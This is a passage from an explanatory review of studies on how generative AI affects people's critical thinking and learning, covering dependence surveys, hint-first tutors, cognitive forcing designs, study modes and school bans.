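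### Use and dependence

The results also depend on whether researchers measure dependence on AI or how often people use it. In *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, students who were more dependent on AI scored lower on critical thinking (−0.38 standard deviations per standard deviation of dependence). How often they used AI was almost unrelated to their scores (0.02).

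A correlation between dependence on AI and poor critical thinking may not show that dependence does the harm, because researchers often define dependence partly by its supposed result. The scale in *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* includes weakened independent thinking as a component, and students rate whether they turn to AI before thinking a problem through. Anyone who agrees has already reported thinking less, so a correlation with poor critical thinking is almost guaranteed.

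Another definition can reverse the result. *GenAI dependence and graduate students' research creativity* reports that graduate students who were more "functionally" dependent on AI showed more critical thinking. It attributes this to the work of setting goals, writing prompts and looking for errors. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) treats the overall effect as an open question and examines what makes people evaluate AI output.

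### Why people misjudge their own reliance

Someone who writes a report with AI doesn't see the one they would have written alone, so they have nothing to compare their thinking with. A clear explanation can also make people feel they understand something until they have to explain it themselves. That may be why the Turkish students who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less.

People also need some of the skill being measured to rate their own thinking accurately. Gerlich asked how often people reflect on their own biases, and careless people may rate themselves higher than careful people do because they don't notice the times they failed to reflect. Embarrassment can also affect answers, and may explain some of the denials in the philosophy course that Rismanchian and colleagues studied.

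These errors can bias the results in either direction. Surveys understate any harm if heavy users overrate their thinking, and overstate it if heavy users underrate their thinking because they have read that AI makes people stupid.

Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed participants one-to-one about their AI use, then tested their reasoning with seven short problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Participants got an average of 68% right. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with hard problems tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.36.

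But only 22 people took part, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to slightly above zero. Two participants reported using AI during the reasoning questions. The approach is better than asking people how well they think, but the study is too small to show whether people who feel they have lost patience are right about the effect on their reasoning.

In a much larger study, Sarah Baldeo observed 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada doing simulated work tasks and then asked them how they felt, according to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*. Those who relied heavily on AI, especially by accepting its output unchanged, were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking" and were less confident in their own reasoning. People who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions were more confident.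 Participants chose how to use AI, so confident people may simply be more willing to challenge its suggestions.

So people may have some idea of how much they rely on AI, but they seem worse at judging what they lose by doing so, as the participants in the city council experiment were.

The surveys by Lee, Gerlich and Choudhuri all lack an independent record of what participants did. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could collect usage data and ask people questions inside the tool. With permission, researchers could then match each person's answers with their usage data to measure how far stated reliance differs from actual reliance.

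### Reasons, deadlines and everyday tasks

Surveys are better for finding out why people do or don't think about an answer. In Lee's survey, 116 of the 319 participants gave wanting to avoid a bad outcome as a reason for thinking about answers. One pharmacist used ChatGPT to help write a professional development record, then checked it because an error could lead to suspension. Only 13 participants mentioned wanting to build their skills, which suggests that product designers can't count on users to protect their own abilities at work.

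Others had reasons not to check. Some found the task trivial, and 58 said they had difficulty judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject. Eleven said checking wasn't their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns that colleagues would verify and rewrite. That person would count as not thinking critically, even though the team as a whole did think critically.

People also use AI for far more than experiments can cover. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In RAND's survey, 37% of high school students used AI to brainstorm or to get a better explanation of an assignment, their most common uses. Asking for an explanation is closer to what the more successful programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's trial than to copying an answer, but the survey can't show whether students then did the work themselves.

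Of the reasons people give for not thinking critically, time pressure is the one experiments are most likely to miss, because their deadlines rarely have consequences after the session ends. In Lee's survey, 44 people said they lacked time to think critically. One worked in sales and risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota, so they used AI to save time and had little left to "ponder over the result". An assistant that made this person attempt each task first might improve their thinking, but it would also reduce their sales.

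## Trials of systems built to keep people thinking

Most experiments on AI and thinking compare people who have an assistant with people who have none, so they can't show whether the objective is to blame for any harm. To find out, researchers have to keep the assistant and change what its designers want from it. Several groups have built tools that leave the user some of the thinking, and the homeowner's choice of loan shows how three common designs would work:

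- A *hint-first tutor* asks the homeowner to work out the monthly saving on the 25-year loan, which is about $125. If the homeowner then gets stuck, it suggests comparing that saving with the $5,000 in fees. It gives the answer, 40 months, only after an attempt.
- A *judgement-first interface* asks the homeowner to choose a loan, then shows its own recommendation and lets them change their mind.
- A *draft challenger* needs something to respond to, such as a note that the 30-year loan is best because its payment is lowest. It asks how many extra payments there would be and leaves the homeowner to revise the note.

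### A physics tutor that asks for an attempt

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave hints before answers in a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023 and published the study in 2025. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, they instructed the tutor to encourage students to try a problem themselves before it revealed the answer. Students did the same activities as in class, and the tutor had the feedback notes Kestin planned to use there.

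Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial in which 194 physics students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group had an ordinary class, in which students solve problems together with an instructor's help, while the other worked at home with an AI tutor. The groups then swapped. Students scored an average of 4.4 on a test after the tutor lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the preliminary analysis, their scores rose about twice as much with the tutor, which implies a starting score of about 2.8.

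Students also reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor, so making people try first doesn't have to be unpopular. It did take extra work from the teachers, who wrote and refined instructions for each lesson.

The trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared tutor can teach introductory material better than a well-taught class. It is weaker evidence that withholding answers helps, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Students with the tutor could also set their own pace and get personal feedback, which the researchers believe helped. The Turkish school trial included an ordinary chat window, and its hints-only tutor avoided the harm but taught students no more than a textbook did.

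### Deciding before the advice appears

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea under the name *cognitive forcing functions*, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to keep people thinking in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The three designs made them decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These designs produced similar results, so the table combines them.

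| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to pause helped them catch the AI's errors, but they still did much worse than people with no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. They also rated the system as more complex. They wanted to use it slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance.

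Overall accuracy barely changed, although people caught more of the AI's errors. The averages imply that people made to think first chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its advice at once. That 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be partly noise, but if it is real, it offsets most of the 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, making people think first would then lower accuracy by about 4 points. More reliable advice leaves fewer errors to catch, so the case for making people think first depends more on what they learn by doing so, which the experiment didn't measure.

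The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called *need for cognition* that Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, people high in the trait chose the best complete swap 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The rest did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be chance. Yet the people who benefited most trusted and liked the forcing designs less than having advice at once.

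### Training the help for learning instead of accuracy

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) traced, on a small scale, every step from a system's objective to its users' ability. They trained only a *policy*, a rule for choosing what kind of help to show, and not the assistant's answers.

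Participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible. For each question the policy could show no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request the recommendation. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help largely at random. Software then learned which kind worked best in each situation, using this reward:

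reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here *p* is 1 if the person gets the current question right, and *d* is 1 if they later get a similar question right without help. When the weight λ is 0, the software optimizes only for accuracy on the current question, and when λ is 1, it optimizes only for learning.

For example, suppose a recommendation gives someone an 80% chance of being right now and a 60% chance of being right alone later, while an explanation by itself gives 65% and 70%. The recommendation is better if the objective is accuracy now, and the explanation is better if the objective is learning. When the two objectives are combined, the explanation becomes the better choice once λ, the share of weight given to learning, exceeds 0.6.

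The learned policies differed. For people low in need for cognition, the learning policy relied mainly on explanations without recommendations. The accuracy policy tended to show recommendations when the AI was right and hide them when it was wrong. It could do this because the researchers had given the software a record of which answers were wrong, information a real assistant doesn't have about its own answers.

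They then randomly assigned new participants to the policies, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another, and tested everyone without help before and after. The policy tuned for accuracy improved people's decisions. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with it, more than the AI's 71% or the 59% they got on their own. In the second, people both high and low in need for cognition made significantly better decisions with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy.

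Tuning for learning mostly didn't work. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the final test after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy, but no better than people who had seen a recommendation and explanation every time. In the larger experiment, which compared six policies, the choice of policy had no significant overall effect on learning, and the learning policy did not do significantly better than any other.

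The objective changed what appeared on the screen and how well people did at the time, but there is little sign that it changed what they could do afterwards. Sessions lasted about 14 minutes, which left little time to learn. Buçinca and colleagues also point out that the software could only choose among four kinds of help, none of which reliably teaches, so changing its objective could do little to improve learning.

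People could not have told from their impressions which policy taught them more. In the second experiment, those high in need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, though their test scores didn't differ significantly between the two.

The second experiment also suggests that engaged people don't always resist bad advice. When people low in need for cognition got explanations without recommendations, they learned more than when they got both, but they also followed wrong advice more often. They may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it plausible.

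### Assistants that question a draft

Evidence on draft challengers is the most limited. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two related systems. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether learning that the artist worked during a revolution changes a viewer's interpretation. Privy helps people who build AI products look for privacy risks, makes them judge how serious each risk is, and phrases possible fixes as questions. Both systems require users to contribute something before offering more help.

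Thirteen people used ArtBot and twelve used the AI version of Privy. Many paused to consider their own view before continuing, and some said the systems' questions raised points they hadn't thought of. Others were mildly frustrated. Some ArtBot users wanted an authoritative interpretation, and some Privy users expected it to write the whole privacy review. Experts occasionally found the questions condescending, while novices sometimes treated the system as an authority. The paper reports users' reactions and not measured performance, so it shows the drawbacks of this design more clearly than the benefits.

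The city council experiment gives some indirect support, since people who got a chatbot only after working alone wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had one. Another approach is to teach people to challenge their own drafts. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial that Bocconi University researchers ran with the company. More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing advice for the university shop. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get ChatGPT, a short exercise in reasoning about cause and effect, both or neither.

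ChatGPT raised students' marks by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The exercise didn't raise marks, but students who did it were clearer about when their ideas might fail and produced a wider range of ideas. Students who had both ChatGPT and the exercise showed both benefits. The trial measured the students' work rather than what they could do later, but it suggests that not everything that makes people think has to be built into the assistant.

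### The study modes of 2025

OpenAI added *study mode* to ChatGPT in July 2025. Its stated aim is to help students "learn something — not just finish something" (quoted in Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). The same year, Anthropic released Learning Mode and Google released Guided Learning. Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and uses short questions to check understanding, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025).

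Study mode changes the assistant's instructions rather than its training. OpenAI wrote the instructions with teachers and other specialists, and said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works. At launch, OpenAI was using instructions to restrain a model it had trained to be helpful in the usual way.

Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) found study mode good at specific questions. When the writer deliberately got the exponent wrong in a scientific notation problem, it caught the error and explained the correction. With an essay on social media, it said it would not write the paper, but then listed arguments to choose from and suggested a thesis with blanks to fill in. It also gave a fair critique of the opening paragraph, then rewrote it as an "example".

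*TeachLM* (2025) reports an informal assessment of all three companies' modes, based on dozens of test conversations. It calls their teaching "rudimentary" and says they sometimes gave away answers and handled confusion badly. The testers were presenting a teaching model of their own, but Edutopia made the same complaint about answers.

OpenAI, the maker of study mode, ran the fullest trial of it. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the company reports randomly assigning more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with one of two versions of study mode or with ordinary online resources, such as Google Search with AI Overviews switched off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, equivalent to an average rising from 60 to 69. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had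 cut into study time.

OpenAI compared study mode with no AI, not with ordinary ChatGPT, so the result is encouraging about studying with AI but doesn't show that guiding questions work better than answers. Google's LearnLM team tested Guided Learning in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, and that trial has the same limit because the comparison classes had standard lessons.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial that did compare two ways of using ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some had unrestricted ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with written advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. Both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions than the browsing group, but neither did detectably better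 or worse on an unaided test. The practice was short, though, and written advice is a weaker intervention than a mode that withholds answers.

OpenAI has responded to its mixed results by developing measures that follow students over time, including persistence and recall, and is studying them with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. In *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a writer at Durham University is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure after the existing ones give mixed results. The suspicion is reasonable, but exam scores alone miss persistence, and some of the trials without AI suggest that persistence can suffer.

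Figures on use are scarcer than figures on learning. In one week, more than 180,000 teenagers used ChatGPT's study mode, compared with nearly 1.2 million who used its interactive mathematics and science diagrams, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). A weekly count doesn't show how many keep the mode on or open an ordinary chat when they tire of the questions. Parents can now set hours when new chats start in study mode, according to ABP Live's *5 ChatGPT Features Parents Should Know About*.

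### Ten papers in 18,000

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the AI industry and the researchers around it have neglected deskilling and addiction. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to cognitive or mental health, and none concerned deskilling. They also found that companies' technical reports from 2022 to 2025 gave the subject little attention compared with hate speech, illegal content, misuse and factual errors.

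The gap is so large that a better search would probably not close it, but the keywords might miss a paper on "overreliance". The main search also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, such as the one where von Davier's group presented ArtBot and Privy. The count shows that the people who train models rarely publish on deskilling, not that nobody studies it.

One of the two remedies Chalkidis and Søgaard propose is *critical AI feedback*, in which an assistant occasionally asks the user to check a step, narrow a request or reflect on an answer. In their example, a short instruction led DeepSeek V3.2 to respond to a recipe request with questions instead of a long answer. They consider such instructions only a simple first step and suggest rewarding critical thinking during training. Such a reward would resemble the learning term in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, whose results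 suggest it would be much harder to get right than a reward for accuracy.

The other proposal is *disengagement*. A soft version would detect heavy reliance and suggest a break, and a hard version would enforce a time limit. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect the people most at risk to ignore suggestions. According to OpenAI figures reported by InfoCom, teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

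Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies will adopt either remedy voluntarily, because critical feedback makes a product slower and more demanding, and disengagement reduces traffic and income. They note that free plans already limit use, but for financial reasons. They therefore want public information campaigns and regulation, and mention new rules in China that include time limits and reminders.

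Study mode shows that companies have some incentive to build systems that keep people thinking, at least where schools and parents influence the choice of product. But a company risks little by offering an optional mode, because anyone who dislikes it can leave it off. The argument about incentives applies much better to the default assistant, which the homeowner would use.

### The case for simply answering

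A company that made its default assistant withhold answers would risk losing users to a competitor that didn't. None of these trials tested this directly, since participants had no rival product to switch to. Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides some indirect evidence, because many people uninstalled the extension that forced them into AI Mode. If users respond to a demanding assistant the same way, the design would protect only those who stayed, who probably need it least.

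People don't always dislike friction. Students in Kestin's study were more engaged by a tutor that made them try first. Buçinca and colleagues found no trade-off between learning and enjoying the task, and Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broader search results as highly as narrow ones. People seem to object mainly when friction gets in the way of their goal, so a sales worker with a daily quota may mind it more than a student preparing for an exam.

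Students say they want more help that makes them think. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays by students at three schools in Switzerland on whether AI changes what it means to learn. Of these essays, 80% linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking, and 53% described AI that supports thinking, for example by asking questions or holding back solutions. These are stated preferences. The weekly figures for study mode are closer to revealed preferences, and they suggest that far fewer students choose such help than praise it.

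Even if users stayed, withholding answers would have drawbacks. A 30-second delay on 20 questions a day adds up to ten minutes of waiting. An accountant who already understands break-even points gains nothing from a hint about them. An assistant that guesses who needs practice will sometimes guess wrong, and it puts the company's view of which skills matter ahead of the user's. The accuracy cap in the knowledge-collapse model would also make the advice worse.

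A less paternalistic option is to let users tell an assistant in advance which skills they want to keep, much as experimental feeds let people weight their own values. The assistant would then ask them to try a task themselves only when it uses one of those skills. This would put their considered view ahead of the impulse to get a quick answer, but it wouldn't help people who don't realise they are losing a skill.

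### School bans

Some school systems have chosen to remove the tools instead. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. A general ban keeps tutors that give hints first out of the classroom, along with assistants that just give answers, and it does little to limit students' use of AI on their phones at home.

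The districts have only limited research to guide them. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The districts could add to that evidence when they relax the bans. They could randomly assign some schools to get an ordinary assistant, some to get a tutor that gives hints first, and the rest to wait. Testing students without help a year later would show whether the assistant's design matters. OpenAI's trial did not make this comparison.
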